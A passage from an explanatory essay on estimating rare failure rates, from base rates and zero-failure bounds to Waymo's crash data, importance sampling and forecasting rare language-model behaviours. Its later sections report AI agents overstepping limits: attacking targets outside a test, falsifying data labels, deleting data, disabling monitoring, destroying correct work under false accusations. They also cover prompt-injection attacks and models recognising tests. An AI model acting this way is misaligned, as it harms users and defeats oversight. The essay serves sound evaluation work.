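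This is a reasonable reply where a flag leads only to a check. If missing a case is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a crime exceeds about 1%. The 52% of German reports that were relevant is far above that threshold, while the 0.09% in the invented example is far below it. But a critic may consider an unnecessary check much more harmful than this assumes. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, told Meister that false reports intrude on intimate privacy, particularly that of minors. If a false report is more than 1.07 times as bad as a missed case, the 2024 reports do more harm than good by the same arithmetic. The threshold should also be much higher if a company or police force acts on a flag without checking it, for example by closing an account or searching a home.

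EU privacy rules forbid companies to monitor messages without users' consent, and a temporary exemption for voluntary scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026. The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically. By late June, according to Meister, it was still receiving over 10,000 a month and could not link a slight decline to the lapse. Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning on other legal grounds, so the figures are weak evidence of how many reports the police would receive if scanning stopped.

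### Test sets with too many positives

The BKA's reports come from real use, but a developer usually has to test a classifier before release. At a base rate of one in a million, a random sample would need a billion images to include about 1,000 illegal ones, and someone would have to label them all. Developers therefore build *enriched* test sets, to which they add many more positives than occur in the field. An enriched set can measure sensitivity well. Its positive predictive value, though, is mostly a product of the mix that the developer chose, as the image classifier shows:

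| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

A developer who tests on 1,000 illegal and 1,000 legal images will probably see about 900 true flags and one false one. Telling customers that "99.9% of flags are correct" would accurately describe the test, but a much smaller share of flags would be correct in the service, where illegal images are far rarer.

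The standard correction is to re-weight the results so that each class counts as much as it does in the field:

weight of each positive = field base rate / test base rate

weight of each negative = (1 − field base rate) / (1 − test base rate)

The weights are 0.000002 for each illegal image and almost exactly 2 for each legal one. The 900 true flags then count as 0.0018 and the one false flag as 2, so the positive predictive value is 0.0018 / 2.0018, or 0.09%, which agrees with the formula.

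The whole estimate rests on a single false flag. One error in 1,000 legal images is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere between about 0.0025% and 0.56%, so the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 0.016% to 3.4%. If the test had produced no false flags, the re-weighted estimate would have been 100%. When the field base rate is very low, evaluators should therefore spend most of their labelling effort on negatives. Once the system is running, they can also label a random sample of the cases it flags. This measures the positive predictive value directly, without requiring the base rate, but it doesn't measure how many cases the system misses.

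Re-weighting also assumes the positives and negatives in the test are as hard to classify as those in the field. Suppose the classifier never flags an easy legal image, such as a landscape, but wrongly flags 10% of hard ones, such as photographs of children at the beach. If 1% of the legal images in the test are hard, the false positive rate is 0.1%. If 5% of the legal images on a family photo service are hard, the rate there is 0.5%, and a billion legal images produce five million false flags instead of one million. Correcting the base rate doesn't fix this error, because the number of illegal images hasn't changed. The test's estimate of sensitivity can also be wrong if the test contains mostly old, familiar images and the field contains new ones.

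Evaluators can extend the method by weighting easy and hard cases separately. To do this, they have to recognise in advance what makes a case hard, have enough labelled examples of each kind, and know how common each kind is in the field, which they can sometimes estimate without knowing every case's true label. For an air defence system, a friendly jet with a working transponder is easy and one with a dead transponder is hard. If every false alarm involves a dead transponder, and the share of friendly jets with one rises from 1% in a trial to 30% in a war, the false positive rate will be 30 times the rate in the trial. If every jet in the trial had a working transponder, evaluators have no hard cases to re-weight.

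## How many error-free trials a reliability claim needs

A system that makes no errors in a test probably still has a true error rate above zero. Evaluators can calculate how high that rate could plausibly be.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system makes a harmful error with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on another. The chance of n trials without an error is then (1 − p)^n. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

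(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 error-free trials, the bound is 0.3%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials. The limit calculated earlier for the Patriot was one wrong firing per 228,000 sorties. Demonstrating it would have taken about 680,000 sorties without a wrong firing, over 16 times as many as the coalition flew.

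The 95% means that a system with an error rate at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a system which passed is safe may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be safe beforehand. A system that passes can still make many errors. At an error rate just under 1 in 10,000, a service that makes a million decisions a day would make almost 100 harmful errors daily.

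### Good systems often fail the test

The zero-failure test is also hard on good systems. If a system's true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it will make 1.5 errors on average in 30,000 trials. Its chance of making none is only 22%. Testers can improve these odds by running a longer test and allowing some errors:

| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
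|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | 194,000 | 82% | Over 99% |

In every row, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. A developer who expects their system to be only slightly better than the limit should therefore plan a test much larger than 30,000 trials, or build a much better system.

Testers have to choose the row before testing starts. If they plan for 30,000 trials, see one error and then extend the test to 47,400, a system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%. Checking results as they arrive requires stopping rules designed for it.

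### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Some industries set far stricter limits. Civil aviation, for example, allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even if a critical system meets this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that use the system has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

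*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A test that ends at the first failure is also very weak. If it rejects a good system only 5% of the time, it accepts a system ten times as likely to fail more than half the time. Waiting for three failures mostly solves that problem, but would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

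Fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough. For one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves the rare ones for last.

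Another proposal was to have several separately written programs vote on each answer. If three versions failed independently, each once in 10,000 hours, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence predicts. Testing whether highly reliable versions fail independently could take over 1,000 years.

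These arguments are convincing for limits like aviation's, but they don't rule out testing for a limit of 1 in 10,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that *IEC 61508*, an international standard for industrial safety systems, similarly recommends statistical testing but notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

Testing is also easier when a system can make decisions much faster in a test than in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that the million-year test would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month in use and can process ten a second in a test. An AI system that reads patient records or flagged messages can also work through stored cases much faster than new ones arrive. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct, and if a panel of experts needs ten minutes per case, 30,000 cases take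 5,000 hours.

### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a rate like that to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

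A decade later, Waymo has almost reached the first figure. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It compares crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
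| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes. At the human rate, there would have been about 58. A count this small leaves the true rate uncertain, but its 95% upper bound is only 0.029 per million miles, less than one-seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average human drivers on the same kinds of streets.

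The exact size of the reduction is less certain. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It calculated this figure after raising the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74% rather than 82%, and the number of avoided crashes would be about 510.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. It found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. The same comparison isn't possible for every company, because studies of crash rates are confined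 to operators that publish their mileage (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a record of no deaths would give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and three would raise it to 2.9. The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to demonstrate it. The national rate is also a rough comparison, since it includes motorcycles and motorways, and risk varies greatly between places. Human drivers' rate of serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

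The data don't support some other claims either. The comparison excludes freeways and includes no cities with appreciable snowfall. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that an overall rate can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Waymo's breakdown partly addresses this, showing 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

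This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument that companies couldn't show from test drives alone that their cars were safe *before* releasing them. Waymo accumulated most of its mileage by running a service. For other irreversible decisions, gathering evidence this way means accepting whatever errors occur in the meantime.

### How much is each trial worth?

The zero-failure bound assumes independent trials, but test cases often come in groups. An evaluator might write 300 scenarios for a medical assistant and create 100 versions of each by changing the patient's age, wording and symptoms. If the assistant misunderstands one version, it will probably misunderstand others in the same group. Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if cases in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. For clusters of m cases, the usual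 approximation is:

effective sample size = total cases / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 30,000 cases in 300 clusters of 100 and a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The test is equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, so the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. This supports a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 900, but not that it is below 1 in 10,000.

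Adding more versions of the same scenarios barely helps, so most evaluators gain far more from a new scenario than from another paraphrase. With 300 scenarios and this correlation, the effective sample cannot exceed 3,000, however many versions each scenario has. Reaching 30,000 would take about 3,270 different scenarios with 100 versions each.

The correction depends on how correlated the errors are, which the evaluator can't estimate from a test with no errors. The estimate has to come from milder errors or an earlier system. The bound also depends on how errors are assumed to vary across scenarios. If each scenario has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with the same overall correlation, the bound is about 0.04% instead of 0.11%. Both figures are well above 0.01%, but an evaluator should report a range rather than present either as exact.

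Trials also have to come from real use, with each kind of case in its real proportion. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose that 0.1% of real cases are of a kind that the test never included, such as friendly jets with dead transponders. Even after thirty thousand clean trials, the system could get all of these cases wrong. The overall bound is then 0.11% again, however well the system handles everything else. Tests designed to find failures can help fill such gaps, but their results need a different calculation.

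### Does an update reset the count?

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse it could make the system. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires the test to use the same version of the software that the reliability claim covers. On this strict view, the count of error-free trials has to start again after every update.

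Waymo pools all its software releases in its crash statistics because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each release. It notes that researchers did the same when they studied automatic emergency braking. Pooling makes sense for measuring whether the service has reduced injuries so far. It can't establish that the next release will be as safe, so Waymo reviews each release separately for that purpose.

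A reset takes less work if the system judges stored cases. The evaluator can run a new triage model on the same 30,000 labelled records within hours. If the output is a free-form plan rather than a label, experts need to review only the cases where the plan has changed. Reusing the cases doesn't work if developers have trained or tuned the model on them. It is also much harder for a car or a software agent, because its actions change what it encounters next.

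Frequent updates create another problem, because a developer whose system fails can revise it and try again. If 14 versions are all exactly at the limit and each takes a fresh test, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The institution running the test should therefore record every attempt, including failures.

### Counting what was known before the test

The zero-failure bound does not account for what engineers knew before the trials, such as results from design reviews, simulations or earlier versions. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge, but it usually requires a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate. Few people could honestly supply one, and a prior chosen for convenience can easily be too optimistic.

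Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to reduce this risk. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method assumes the least favourable prior that fits that belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a version of the method to driverless cars.

Suppose that a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a system's error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The calculation has four steps:

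1. From earlier evidence, the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The assessor doesn't have to say anything more about the prior.
2. The method places that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate that the belief allows.
3. It places the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but the system is most likely to pass a test. These two points together are the worst-case prior.
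4. The odds that the claim is true start at 90:10, or 9. After n clean trials they are 9 × (0.99999 / 0.9999)^n, which is about 9 × e^(0.00009n). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19, which takes about 8,300 clean trials.

This saves 72% of the 30,000 trials that the zero-failure test requires. The same prior confidence that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate would cut the 275 million miles to about 76 million. The saving depends heavily on the prior:

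| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs more trials than the ordinary test requires, because the method assumes that the other half of the probability lies just above the claimed limit. The assessor's initial confidence must also be in an error rate lower than the one claimed. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the rate is at most the claimed 1 in 10,000, the worst-case prior puts all the probability at or just above that limit. Error-free trials can't distinguish these two rates, so the confidence stays at 90% however long the test lasts.

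The basic form of the method still requires independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends it to tests in which one failure makes the next more or less likely.

Critics can object that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In the example, the developer started with odds of 9 to 1, and 8,300 trials only roughly doubled them. A sceptic who started at 50% would be just 68% confident after the same test, and an assessor who started at 95% wouldn't need a test.

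Supporters can reply that the method makes this dependence visible. A regulator who distrusts the developer's 90% can substitute another number and see how many more trials that requires. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents the method as a way to keep the rigour of Bayesian inference while reducing the risk of accidental misuse. Ignoring earlier evidence also has a drawback, since it treats a system with years of good results like one that nobody has examined.

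The reply defends the arithmetic well, but it doesn't justify the 90% confidence. For a simple shutdown system, engineers might justify it with mathematical proofs and the record of similar designs. Littlewood and Strigini observed that radically new software benefits little from experience with earlier designs. This applies strongly to a large neural network, whose developers can rarely prove what it will do on a new input. A long, well-documented record of similar models in similar use would be a better basis for the prior. Without one, an evaluator should expect to run the full 30,000 trials.

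## Finding rare failures by directed testing

Most of those 30,000 trials would cover ordinary cases that almost any system handles correctly. Evaluators can learn more from each trial by choosing cases in which the system is likely to fail, such as friendly jets with dead transponders. The failure rate in these trials will then be higher than in actual use, so evaluators have to correct for their choice of cases to estimate the actual rate.

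### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes this correction. It extends the re-weighting of enriched test sets from two classes to any number of different cases, in four steps:

1. Describe how often each case x occurs in real use, as a probability p(x).
2. Choose a test distribution q(x) that draws likely failures much more often.
3. Draw N cases from q, run the system on each and record the failures.
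4. Weight each failure by p(x) / q(x), its real probability over its test probability. Add up the weights and divide by N.

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the general formula:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[case i fails] × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The term 1[case i fails] equals 1 if case i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can draw every failure that occurs under p.

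Suppose a radar classifier always fails in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 in 100,000 real cases, and never fails otherwise. A random test of 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no failures. If the test distribution draws this situation 10% of the time, the same number of cases will include about 1,000 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimated failure rate is 1,000 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Random testing would need about 110 million cases to be as precise.

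The classifier might also fail in a second situation, one that has a real probability of 1 in 10,000 but that the test never draws because nobody thought of it. The true failure rate would then be 11 in 100,000, but the estimate would still be 1 in 100,000, and its 95% interval, from 0.94 to 1.06 in 100,000, would not reflect the error. The random test would have had a 67% chance of finding at least one failure.

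Including the second situation in the test distribution hardly helps if it is drawn very rarely. If it makes up one in a million cases, a test of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of missing it. If it does appear, its weight is 100, and the estimated failure rate jumps to about 1%, which is about 90 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many failures.

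Drawing half the cases from real use and half from the distribution that favours failures is a partial safeguard, because no weight can then exceed 2. The 5,000 cases from real use have a 39% chance of including the second situation, and a single appearance would raise the estimate to about 21 in 100,000, which is at least the right order of magnitude. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that importance sampling works with mixtures of this kind, a technique often called umbrella sampling.

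The method also requires the real probabilities, which nobody knows for radar tracks in a future war. This is partly easier for language models. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and evaluators with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely any reply is to a given prompt, but they still don't know how likely a user is to write that prompt.

### Tests that find failures without measuring their rate

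A developer who only wants to fix a fault doesn't need to know how often it occurs. In *adaptive stress testing*, a search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. The algorithm receives a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. Over many runs, it gets closer to finding the most likely ways for the system to fail, which engineers can study.

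If the simulator's probabilities are right, the combined probability of the failures found is a lower limit on the total probability of failure, since other failures can only add to it. The search gives no upper limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes two ways optimising for failures can mislead. The search may find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong kinds of input.

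*Accelerated testing* exposes a system to more faults or worse conditions than it usually meets. Manufacturers run components hot to make them wear out sooner, and software testers inject errors, as Rabanser and colleagues did when they made agents' tools fail 20% of the time. Evaluators can convert the result into a rate if they know how common the condition is:

contribution to the overall error rate = frequency of the condition × error rate under it

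A test might keep both Link 16 and IFF down throughout and find that the classifier mislabels 2% of friendly jets. If each system is down 1% of the time in use and they fail independently, both are down for one track in 10,000, and errors under this condition occur once per 500,000 tracks. If the same fault always disables both, they occur once per 5,000. The same test result can therefore give estimated error rates that differ a hundredfold, depending on how the failures are related. On the Gettysburg, both systems had been failing for weeks, so treating their failures as independent would have been hard to defend.

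Benchmarks for agents increasingly inject faults too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* traces the field's growth from two benchmarks in 2023 to a large but fragmented collection by early 2026. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) introduces a later example, CAVE-BENCH, which has 365 tasks and 685 staged interactions across six domains. In each task, a message accuses an agent of a mistake in work that is correct.

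Some agents damaged work even after recognising the evidence that it was correct. They damaged work they had just finished more often than work backed by saved evidence. The *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, also affected how often the same model caused damage. A company could use these results to choose a harness or improve its records of finished work. To predict how often its own agents will destroy good work, it would also need to know how often users make false accusations.

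### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Work on rare outputs began with narrow cases. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model would produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) across artificial prompts. Several methods from 2026 deal with longer outputs or much lower probabilities.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied importance sampling to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 samples drawn directly from the model. But 10,000 direct samples are too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000, where importance sampling would help most.

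*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by breaking the path to a rare output into levels. The method estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before, then multiplies these chances. For example, nine levels with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion, but no level requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The paper also introduces a scoring rule for such estimates, because ordinary absolute error would barely distinguish an estimate of one in a million from one in a billion.

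*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many replies with the original model, so it needs no separate test distribution. The method pauses periodically, uses signals from inside the model to find the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in failure, and shifts computation towards them. When a method of this kind copies a reply, it divides that reply's weight among the copies, so the total probability doesn't change. If the signals are misleading, it can still focus on the wrong replies and miss a failure.

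These methods mostly concern what a model might write in response to given prompts. The chance that an agent deletes a database also depends on its files, its permissions and the results its tools return, and the model doesn't provide probabilities for these.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer may test a thousand queries before release, while users send billions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied how risky the worst query will be among a hundred times as many as were tested, if even the riskiest query in the test rarely causes a failure.

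A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single safe reply reveals little about this probability, but evaluators can estimate it by sampling many replies, or directly calculate the probability of a specific harmful reply. They can therefore learn something about the risk from a query that the model refuses 99 times out of 100, even if the first reply was a refusal.

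The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the much larger n expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

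The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, which implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by a constant factor.

In an invented test, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 3 to 2, so each further tenfold increase should multiply it by two thirds:

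| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 26% (forecast) |

The same curve gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold. It also helps to estimate the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure if each query receives one reply:

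aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is about 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among up to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

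The new method's advantage was largest when estimating the share of queries above a threshold that no or almost no test queries had crossed. Its estimates were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of at least 2,000. Modelling typical queries well therefore did little to help estimate the risk from the most dangerous ones.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 complete replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted when the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

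The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job. They then used these prompts while asking the same model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 14 points.

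These results are good evidence that dangerous queries can follow a predictable pattern, but weaker evidence about irreversible decisions in practice. The forecasts covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while a developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion real ones needs a forecast across six. Each forecast relies on a line through ten points, which can change a lot if one point changes, and has no uncertainty range. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt. Choosing an action in a multiple-choice question is also quite different from taking it.

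The number of samples needed is another obstacle. Sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries means generating 100,000 replies, which is feasible for short text. The same test of an agent would take 100,000 complete runs, each with its own copy of the files and databases the agent might destroy.

### Developers' tests for destructive actions

AI companies publish the results of such tests in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's safety and abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete each task. It compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for confirmation:

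| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra is clearly better than Sol on these tasks. The confirmation policy, which users get by default, cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths, so an evaluator who tested a model without its usual instructions could badly misjudge the product.

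The zeros are harder to interpret because the results table doesn't include the number of runs. By the zero-failure bound, no destructive actions in 200 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, and none in 10,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.03%. Even a precise rate would apply only to deliberately difficult tasks. If one real task in 1,000 contained a similar trap, Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions would mean about one unauthorised transaction in 23,000 real tasks. OpenAI would have to measure separately how often such traps occur.

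Small changes in a scenario can also greatly change the failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none.

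A rate per attempt can also be misleading when the attacker is deliberate, because an attacker who finds a working method can keep using it. The method's past frequency is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will appear next. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages, files or other material an agent reads. The attacks' aims included destroying data and making unauthorised payments. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol.

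Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two dedicated tests of destructive behaviour. One uses a simulated computer system, and the other uses resampling, in which a model redoes part of an earlier session. In June, Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressions. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

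### When models recognise a test

A test result may not apply to real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra had already shown such signs often, and Apollo Research found that it expressed this awareness in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning effort.

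Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognize a test, both inside the models and in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means investigators linked the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

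If a model recognises a share r of tests as tests and makes no errors in them, the measured error rate is (1 − r) times the true one. At r = 50%, the measured rate is half the true one, which matters little beside the other uncertainties, but at r = 99% it is a hundredth of the true one. Scenarios with an obvious chance to do something catastrophic may be especially easy to recognise, so an average across all tests can hide the distortion in the scenarios that matter most.

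A test can also overstate the danger, because a model may behave carelessly when it believes nothing real is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its challenges were simulated, but could not tell how much this influenced its attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged a target to be fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

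cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour, in either direction. This seems right, since the correction to an error rate depends on both. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and therefore reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Evaluators would need to compare a model's behaviour in the same scenarios with and without the awareness.

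### Replaying real work

The most promising reply is to replace invented scenarios with real ones. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Another language model simulated the results of their tool calls, so nothing they did could damage a real system.

OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour (a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems) in 34 of Astra's turns, or 0.063%, and 73 of Sol's, or 0.135%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The tasks came from ordinary work, so these rates are much closer to real frequencies than rates from deliberately difficult scenarios, though only for OpenAI's own staff.

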